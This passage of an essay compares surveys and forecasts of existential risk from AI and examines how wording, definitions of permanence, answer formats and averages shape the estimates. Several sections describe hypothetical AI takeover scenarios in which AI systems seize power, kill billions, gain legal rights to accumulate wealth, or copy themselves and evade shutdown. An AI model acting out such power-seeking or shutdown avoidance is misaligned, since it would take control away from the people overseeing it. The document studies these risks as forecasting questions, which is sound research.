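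Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected a different bias, toward junior researchers, whose emptier inboxes would make them more likely to reply. She ignored her own invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely as the average author to take part. But 59% of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%. Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics. Checking for bias among the people who were invited can't correct for that omission.

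None of these checks says much about the opinions of the 85% who never answered. Grace argues that it would take a massive bias to create the headline result, and if the alternative is that researchers see almost no risk, she is right. A much smaller bias could change the median, though. If 48% of non-respondents would have given an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, instead of the 58% among respondents, the share across everyone contacted would be:

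(15% × 58%) + (85% × 48%) = 49.5%

The median would then be below 5%, perhaps at 2% or 3%. Almost half the field would still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, though people who write "5%" may mean something far smaller. It is therefore much safer to conclude that many AI researchers see a substantial risk than that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%.

### Similar questions, different people

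The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey from the following month, which asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard AI Impacts' general version of the question.

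| Who answered | Number | Time limit and conditions | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 655 | Next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Leaders in existential risk, February 2026 | 59 | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | 89 | No deadline, AI companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience after the talk | 89 | Same | 60–80% | 56.9% |

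The lowest answer any leader gave was 5%, the same as the researchers' median. Most of the gap between the groups probably comes from who was asked. The wording is nearly identical, and the leaders' deadline was about a quarter shorter, which should have lowered their answers. Even the researchers who had thought most about the subject had a median of only 9%. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but the researchers' answers had hardly moved in the eventful year before October 2023. They may have risen since then, and the unpublished 2024 survey would help show whether they have.

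The organisers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who were already convinced of the danger. The leaders may still be right, since they have also spent the most time on the question. But the 25% and 5% estimates come from different groups of experts, one of which exists because its members are worried.

The leaders' comments also show that they understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that a disempowered future might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third took the word to mean that few or none of our values survive. If people who work on this full-time disagree about the word, AI researchers who had barely thought about it before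 opening a survey are unlikely to have agreed on a meaning.

Nearly three-quarters of the leaders also wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. It's unclear whether the probability question covered that outcome.

#### The Harvard audience

The Harvard answers are even higher but harder to compare. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are conditional forecasts, and the assumption may have raised them. Respondents also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and only the lowest range, "under 5%", was below the AI researchers' median.

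The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk and then co-wrote the study. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same probabilities as people who didn't, so familiarity doesn't explain the high starting figure. Self-selection and the added assumption are more likely reasons.

After a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation that included counterarguments, and questions from the audience, 29 of the 89 people raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The biggest shift was among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares describe the changes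 as people updating their beliefs, and point out that average confidence in the answers also rose. Still, 35 of the 89 people changed their answer within about an hour, so they can't have held their original estimates firmly.

#### Agreement instead of probability

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed. Despite the title, he reports no probabilities. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements about the size of the danger referred to "catastrophic risks" without specifying how large a catastrophe had to be.

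Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated in public and still deserve attention. Quoting either percentage alone could therefore give the wrong impression of what respondents think.

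Field's survey is more useful for comparing groups who answered the same questions at the same time. Asked on a five-point scale whether catastrophic risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. This very large gap supports the view that results depend heavily on who answers. However, there were only about ten safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship programme in which Field himself took part.

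Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people may have read the research because they were already worried. Field also had respondents read a short article, in most cases a warning about AI or other new technology. Their opinions barely changed, which counts against his explanation, at least for people who already work in the field.

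### Asking researchers what worries them most

A team at University College London thought that asking researchers for the probability of extinction was the wrong approach. They surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers to an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

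Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they present the result as a corrective to the attention given to long-term dangers. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and for using a format that reveals little about how varied researchers' concerns are.

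The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for disempowerment (1.0%) and "alignment and control" (4.0%), which included worries about handing important decisions to AI without knowing whether it shares our interests. Some answers fell into more than one category, so the three together come to at most 8.4%. The existential category also combined "catastrophic or irreversible harm", which blurs the distinction between a disaster humanity recovers from and one it doesn't. By any of these counts, only a small minority named a permanent loss as their greatest worry.

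Each team has criticised the other's methods. Grace gives the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey as 4%, against 15% for her own AI Impacts survey, while they give theirs as 7.6%. The two sides count different responses. O'Donovan's team sent 99,516 invitations. People started 7,595 surveys (7.6%) and finished 5,318 (5.3%), and the team analysed 4,260 (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% covers everyone who answered at least one question, and about 14% reached the end. Counting only finished surveys, AI Impacts' rate is nearly three times as high, perhaps because it paid people and O'Donovan's team didn't.

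The difference between the questions matters more here than the low response rate. The 3.4% is the share of respondents who worry most about existential risk, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability that respondents gave. Suppose every AI researcher thought there was a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment and was certain that AI would flood the internet with misinformation. Many would name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is certain and already happening. The same researchers could then produce both a result of 3% in the London survey and a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

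The two teams also surveyed broadly similar groups. O'Donovan and colleagues sampled from everyone who had posted papers in four areas of AI to an online archive, which brings in more people who apply AI in other fields, whereas AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading conferences and journals. This may account for some of the difference in results, but AI Impacts' own data suggest that it isn't the main reason, because its respondents answered much like O'Donovan's when asked about concerns instead of probabilities. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of its respondents how much concern each of eleven possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%.

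## Turning permanence into a question that could be settled

AI Impacts asked about "permanent" disempowerment, but nobody can observe that a loss is permanent. A tyranny may fall after more than two centuries, and a collapsed civilisation may rebuild after ten thousand years. This is a problem for forecasters, who need resolution criteria (written rules for deciding whether a question resolves as yes or no). A question writer can replace permanence with something measurable, such as a population that stays below a certain size for a certain time. Otherwise respondents have to judge permanence for themselves.

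### A million years as a stand-in for forever

The Forecasting Research Institute decided to count. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 people concerned about it, to find out why the disagreement in its 2022 tournament had survived months of argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define an existential catastrophe as any of the following:

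- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

World output was about $100 trillion in 2022, so the second condition means a fall of roughly 99%. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, believe the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. If everyone chooses to become a digital being, that does not count as extinction.

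These rules give forecasters a shared definition of permanence, though they could never settle the question in practice. No panel could meet after an extinction, and nobody can wait a million years to check on a collapse. Forecasters still have to guess how long a collapse would last, but they all judge it against the same million-year threshold. Even Luisa Rodriguez's pessimistic estimate for rebuilding industry from nothing was up to 33,000 years, about a thirtieth of that threshold.

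Such details affected one sceptic's forecast. The sceptic started at 0.1%, thinking mainly about the million years. They then raised their forecast, partly because they realised that a disaster before 2100 would also count if it made extinction nearly certain by 2120 or 2220. Later they worked out that output below $1 trillion implied the deaths of at least 85% of people, and lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

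### The sceptics and the concerned

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy suggested the first candidates.

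Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum, and every two weeks held a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. These are their probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
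|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The final medians differ by a factor of about 170, compared with eight for extinction in the tournament. Most of that gap exists because the institute recruited people from opposite ends of the debate, so the figures can't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. Even so, the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group ended with almost the same estimate.

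The gap probably does not come from misunderstanding, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and thought that past trends were a poor guide to something so new. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that the positions themselves may explain this difference, since anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory.

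Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which they tentatively put at 10%. The study's definition of existential risk did not include permanent loss of control. If it had, this person's forecast might not have fallen.

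### What the definition leaves out

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this objection when the institute announced its results. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. In a typical takeover, he expected the economy to grow enormously and whoever was in power to keep some humans alive.

In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill billions of people as they seize power, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which would still support a very large population. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property, and end up with nearly all the wealth and power without killing anyone. Neither outcome meets the definition. Someone who shared Greenblatt's ratio and put the chance of an existential AI takeover at 40% would have to answer 10%.

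Greenblatt accepts that people may disagree about how bad the peaceful version is. He also noticed that the concerned participants didn't seem to share his expectations. The institute asked both groups how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, 1.6 times their 20% for existential catastrophe. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. These are only ratios of medians, but they suggest that the concerned group expected most such disasters to end in extinction or permanent collapse, while the sceptics expected most to leave survivors who recover. Neither question counted peaceful takeovers, so the answers reveal little about how participants viewed them.

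It is also unclear whose output the $1 trillion refers to. For a separate question about economic growth, the institute excluded production by AI systems outside human control, but its definition of existential catastrophe has no such exclusion. With one, a takeover with a booming AI economy could count as an existential catastrophe, provided that people themselves produced very little for a million years. For someone with Greenblatt's expectations, adding the exclusion could change the answer by far more than the five points that the concerned group's median moved in eight weeks.

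Josh Rosenberg, the study's lead author, replied that the team had first wanted something closer to Toby Ord's definition, which includes lasting dystopia. After interviewing experts, they could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", let alone for the destruction of humanity's potential. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. This choice was reasonable for a study about why people disagree, but the 20% is best read as a minimum for the wider definition, because a consistent forecaster can't give it a lower probability than the narrower one.

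#### Wording a question about takeover

Rosenberg thought a better question would have to specify AI control of resources and power. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He added a second condition: either nobody intended these systems as humanity's successors, or the people who appointed them would later think it would have been much better to align them properly or keep control. This excludes cases where people hand over power willingly and are right to do so. He called it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex.

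People living under such systems could try to answer this without waiting a million years, which is an advantage. However, both conditions are hypothetical, because they concern what AI systems could do and what people would think. The wording also doesn't require permanence, so a takeover that humans reversed after ten years would satisfy it.

The study included a simpler question about when AI will have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". By then AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three sceptics answered "never". Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard this as bad. Rosenberg acknowledged that it would include a world where people chose to defer to AI advisers. In its summary, the Forecasting Research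 Institute admits that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes, and the two groups agreed much more closely on these. The survey treated the outcomes as mutually exclusive and assumed that nothing other than AI causes extinction. "Very low well-being" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

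| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100: people use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| By 2100: AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| By 2100: AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| By 2100: population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| By 2100: very low well-being, mainly through deliberate misuse | 2% | 4% |
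| By 2100: very low well-being, mainly through AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of the six before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the six between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the six between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of the six in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row gives the headline result: over a thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes and the sceptics 30%. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, because medians need not sum to the median of the total.)

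This question has a longer horizon than the original and includes milder outcomes. The forecasts for 2100 make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes. With the original definition, the medians by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. With the six outcomes and the same deadline, they were 35% and 7.6%, a ratio of less than five. Extending the deadline to 3023 reduces the ratio to 1.3, so most of the convergence in the ratio came from including milder outcomes. The gap in percentage points narrowed only because of the longer horizon, since including milder outcomes widened it from 20 points to 27 and extending the deadline then reduced it to 10.

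The groups also had different disasters in mind, at least for this century. The concerned group's six medians sum to 23.5%, including 15.5 points for extinction. The sceptics' sum to about 7.6%, including 0.06 points for extinction and 6.5 for very low well-being. The sceptics thought a miserable world more likely than the concerned group did, perhaps because many of the concerned expected humans to be extinct instead. Lasting misery is one of the outcomes the original definition left out.

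Rosenberg and colleagues did not break down the forecasts for after 2100 by outcome, so extinction could make up much of the sceptics' 30% or almost none of it. The six outcomes also don't have to be permanent, so a population that halved and then recovered would count, as would a miserable decade. The near-agreement is therefore good evidence that the sceptics took severe harm from AI seriously, but weak evidence that they expected an existential catastrophe and just thought it would come later.

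### Signs that people could check sooner

Since nobody can check the final outcome, the institute also looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates of it. Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas and turned the best into questions, most with a 2030 deadline. The question that would most narrow the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

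Most of that small reduction would come from a "no", which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought that answer only 1% likely.

Another question was whether AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030, from a list that included the Millennium Prize problems still unsolved in 2023. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing about existential risk from such a result. A striking advance in AI capabilities may therefore leave this disagreement unchanged.

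McCaslin and colleagues came closer to making disempowerment measurable. Besides freezing assets, their list of warning events for 2030 includes AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months. Journalists and courts could establish whether any of these events had happened. But a country could reverse them all the following year. They were also used only as evidence about another outcome, a human population below 5,000.

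### Leaving permanence to the respondent

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". He asked two versions of the question, one about a loss caused by too little technical research on AI safety and one about a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied. The median answer was 20% for the first version and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

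This wording sets no deadline and no threshold for deaths or output, so it can include both of Greenblatt's scenarios. But the phrase "could have been" is hard to interpret. One respondent pointed out that it would cover both the destruction of the world and a future far better than the present that might have been better still, and gave an answer of 20%, which they said split the difference between the two readings. Another answered 50% to the second question but said they would answer about 15% on a narrower reading that excluded futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. A third gave 56% for what they took Bensinger to mean and 38% for what he literally wrote.

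Respondents to the million-year question disagreed about the world, whereas some of Bensinger's respondents would each have given two very different answers depending on how they read his question. His sample also came mainly from organisations that work on AI safety, and he warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. The 30% suggests that many of these researchers feared a great loss of some kind, but it can't show how much of that loss they expected to come from extinction and how much from a good future that fell short of a better one.

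*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers in August 2020 to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then to say how likely it was to be of each kind. They did not have to judge how likely a permanent loss was. Of the 135 people surveyed at AI safety and governance organisations, 75 replied. Their median probabilities for the five listed scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

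Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while most respondents thought at least one scenario quite unlikely. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave these a combined 50%, so even among specialists takeover was only about half of the concern.

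The assumption was very broad. Clarke and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Another reader objected that the definition combines the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, which call for opposite responses. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the answers to choose a policy, but less of one for the researchers, who wanted to find out which scenarios deserved more study.

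### Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities

A forecaster can also divide the question into steps, only one of which concerns permanence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the danger from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have come true, and the last column shows their product.

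| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power with high impact, such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
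| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth step involves a catastrophe whose damage could be counted, which Carlsmith thought 13.5% likely. The fifth step adds permanence and the sixth adds a value judgement. His estimates for these two steps imply that 38% of such catastrophes would be existential (40% × 95%). Separating the steps lets readers find the one they dispute. Someone who thinks humans could live well enough under AI rule might lower the last step to 50%, which would reduce the overall probability of existential catastrophe to 2.7%. Someone who considers the first step certain would raise it to 7.9%.

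The chain still requires a judgement about permanence, but only at the fifth step. It can miss some losses, however. If the fourth step strictly required $1 trillion in damage, it would exclude cases where AI systems gained power by selling useful services. Carlsmith also left out misuse and other dangers from AI, so his 5% was not an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Modest revisions to the individual steps can produce a change that large. If the first five steps rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product doubles. Errors also multiply, so estimates that are slightly too low at every step produce a total that is much too low.

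The choice of steps to multiply also matters. A concerned participant in the 2023 study observed that sceptics tend to list everything that must happen for humanity to die out, while concerned people list everything that must happen for it to survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein start from survival and classify the ways humanity might escape. Suppose there are four escape routes, each with a 20% chance of working if the others fail. The chance that all four fail is 0.8^4, or 41%. That is eight times Carlsmith's result, though the numbers multiplied look no more extreme than his.

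One sceptic in the 2023 study tried both methods. Their direct estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.2%, but multiplying their answers to Carlsmith's questions gave about a hundredth of that. In response, they halved their direct estimate to 0.1%, which was still about fifty times the product.

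## How the form of the question changes the answer

One sceptic estimated existential risk both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in Carlsmith's argument, and the two answers differed by a factor of about 100. Changing the answer format has shifted the public's estimates of the probability of extinction by a factor of more than 500,000.

### Percentages and odds

The evidence comes from the 2023 report in which the Forecasting Research Institute published its tournament results. Besides the experts and superforecasters, Karger's team surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities. These included a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes US president.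 They then filled in X so that a given disaster had a "1-in-X" chance of happening. The medians were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both reductions are nearly six orders of magnitude (a factor of one million). Estimates of catastrophe were also much lower in the second survey.

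There is reason to expect the format to lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction by different factors, which would change extinction as a share of catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 0.001% chance of killing everyone. If 1% is the smallest percentage that comes to mind, they may write "1%" for both. Extinction would then look as likely as catastrophe, even though the person thinks it is a thousand times less likely.

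The lower figures are hard to accept as careful forecasts. Superforecasters and experts agreed on about a 1-in-25,000 chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, 600 times the public's "1 in X" figure for all causes. The public's medians are also suspiciously close to the 1-in-10-million example that respondents had just read.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. Readers of the report have suggested testing the two changes separately. One group could see the same rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another could answer in odds after reading about common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five or a 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident.

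*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think a 1-in-700 chance is larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who made that mistake when giving odds as "1 in X" would enter a huge number to express great danger. The paper also says that frequencies can be clearer than percentages for probabilities below 1%, and it recommends giving a figure in more than one format. A survey could do this by telling anyone who enters 5% that it means 1 in 20, and asking whether they want to change their answer.

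### Does "5%" mean something much smaller?

If the format affected AI researchers as strongly as it affected the public, AI Impacts' median of 5% would mean very little. Critics of the survey argue that something like this may have happened. The percentages people see in daily life, such as a party's chance of winning an election, are mostly between 1 and 99, while people know odds from lotteries and freak accidents. A 0.1% chance therefore sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, although they are equal. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely but not impossible, and has never put a number on that view, will choose a figure that sounds small on the scale provided. On a percentage scale, that could be 5%, even though the equivalent 1 in 20 would sound enormous next to the odds of death by lightning.

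Katja Grace replies to a version of this argument in AI Impacts' FAQ. She says a researcher whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see how they would get to 5. She also asks about the many respondents who gave answers as high as 10% or 50%. If 5% stands for less than 1%, those answers presumably overstate the respondents' real guesses too.

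Her first reply is a good answer to the claim that people round a tiny number up, but the critics' version is about people who have no number in mind to round. Her second reply is more convincing. In the 2022 survey, many respondents answered 0%, and many others gave answers well above a token 5%.

Grace also argues that if the effect were real and lasting, people who had thought more about AI would have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher answers. This evidence is weaker, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Critics add that people may find it hard to abandon a percentage they have already stated.

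The public survey has evidence for both sides. The median for extinction by nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030 and still 1% by 2050, which suggests that people settled on the smallest familiar number. But the median for extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so at least half the respondents, answering in percentages, entered 1 in 100,000 or less when an outcome seemed remote enough. Specialists also give answers well below 1%. In Wave 9 of LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow.

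Some of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, have said that the size of the effect surprised them. One expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change the results substantially. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' 3% by a factor of 10,000, both groups would end up at roughly 1 in 300,000 and their disagreement would disappear. The tournament also gave participants a list of earlier forecasts about AI, starting with one of 5%, which may have anchored their estimates upward.

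In October 2025, Grace knew of no other study that had found the effect. Even if others replicated it, she says, they would still need to work out which format gives more reliable answers. For now, the experiment is a strong reason to distrust the public's percentage estimates of extinction risk, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the experts' estimates.

Psychologists have long known that people give too much weight to a remote possibility when a question draws attention to it, and tend to ignore it otherwise. Karger and colleagues had already suggested fixing the probability and letting forecasters choose the outcome, so that forecasters don't have to estimate tiny probabilities. A researcher might ask what number of deaths from AI has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and then repeat the question for 0.1%. A forecaster might answer 50 million and 2 billion. These answers would place disasters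 of different sizes on one curve, although the researcher would have to ask about very small probabilities before some forecasters' answers reached extinction.

### Answers a hundred billion times apart

People also disagree widely when they answer the same question in the same format. Among the tournament's 88 superforecasters, the highest probability given for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding zeros. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave probabilities spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. For extinction by 2030, their answers spanned a factor of about 10 billion.

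One or two eccentric answers can produce ratios like these, so it helps to ignore the extremes. Among experts and superforecasters combined, excluding seven answers of zero, the 5th percentile forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 in a million and the 95th was 37%, roughly 400,000 times as high. The medians for superforecasters and AI experts differ by only a factor of eight, so knowing which group a forecaster belongs to reveals little about that person's forecast.

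Participants agreed more closely about the risk from nuclear weapons than about the risk from AI. The 95th percentile estimate of yearly extinction risk was about 490,000 times the 5th percentile estimate for AI, and about 6,000 times for nuclear weapons. This may be because forecasters have decades of experience with nuclear weapons and none with superintelligence, although neither has caused an extinction they could learn from.

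The lowest non-zero answer for AI was about 1 in 100 billion. Probably no one can justify a number that low, because the chance of having misunderstood the question, or overlooked a way AI could kill everyone, must be far greater. Checking such forecasts is also impractical, since a researcher would need millions of forecasts to test someone's calibration even at one in a million.

Short-range accuracy doesn't show which of these experts and superforecasters to believe, since it was unrelated to how worried they were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found, however, that members of the public with more accurate short-range forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the long-run risks. This fits the suspicion that unfamiliarity with probabilities raised some of the public's answers.

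### What each average does with the spread

When answers differ this much, the choice of average matters even more than in the earlier examples of medians and means. A third option is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root:

GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This treats an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors, whereas the low one hardly affects the ordinary mean. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows what happens when one of them changes their answer.

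| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12.2% | 0.22% |
| Highest rises to 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 0.25% |
| Lowest falls to 1 in 100 billion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.022% |
| Lowest falls to zero | 1% | 12.2% | 0% |

The highest answer has a large effect on the mean and almost none on the geometric mean, while the reverse is true of the lowest answer. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so analysts usually leave zeros out. This means a forecaster can raise the group's figure by becoming more sceptical. If the most sceptical forecaster moved from 1 in 100 billion to zero, that answer would be left out, and the geometric mean would rise from 0.022% for all five answers to 1.5% for the other four.

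In the tournament data, again without zeros, the mean yearly risk of AI extinction is 0.12%, the median is 0.013% and the geometric mean is 0.0055%. The choice of average can therefore change the headline figure more than twentyfold.

The right average depends on the purpose. A policymaker who thinks each of the five people is equally likely to be right would use the mean, 12.2%. The median shows what a typical respondent said. The geometric mean makes sense if people's errors are mostly multiplicative, but not if the lowest answers are casual ways of saying "practically never".

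The geometric mean does help with comparing catastrophe and extinction, because the ratio of two geometric means always equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios. This isn't true of medians or ordinary means. In the earlier example, three experts put catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 30%, and extinction at 3%, 0.6% and 15%. The geometric means are 11.3% and 3%, so extinction's share of the catastrophe risk is 27%. Taking the geometric mean of the experts' individual shares (75%, 5% and 50%) also gives 27%, so the two methods don't differ as they did for the tournament's medians.

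The effect of the percentage format also depends on which average is used. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers in her surveys would be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. Correcting them would sharply lower the geometric mean, but she says it would leave the median unchanged and the mean almost unchanged.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Paying people for accuracy normally encourages careful answers, but it encourages dishonest ones when the question is about extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt and paying for accuracy once the result is known. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee can collect only if the firm survives, just as forecasters can collect only if humanity does. A forecast of 0% earns the most in that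 case, whatever the employee believes. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave most forecasters alive to collect, but Lehmann doubts that experts would find a reward after a disaster attractive.

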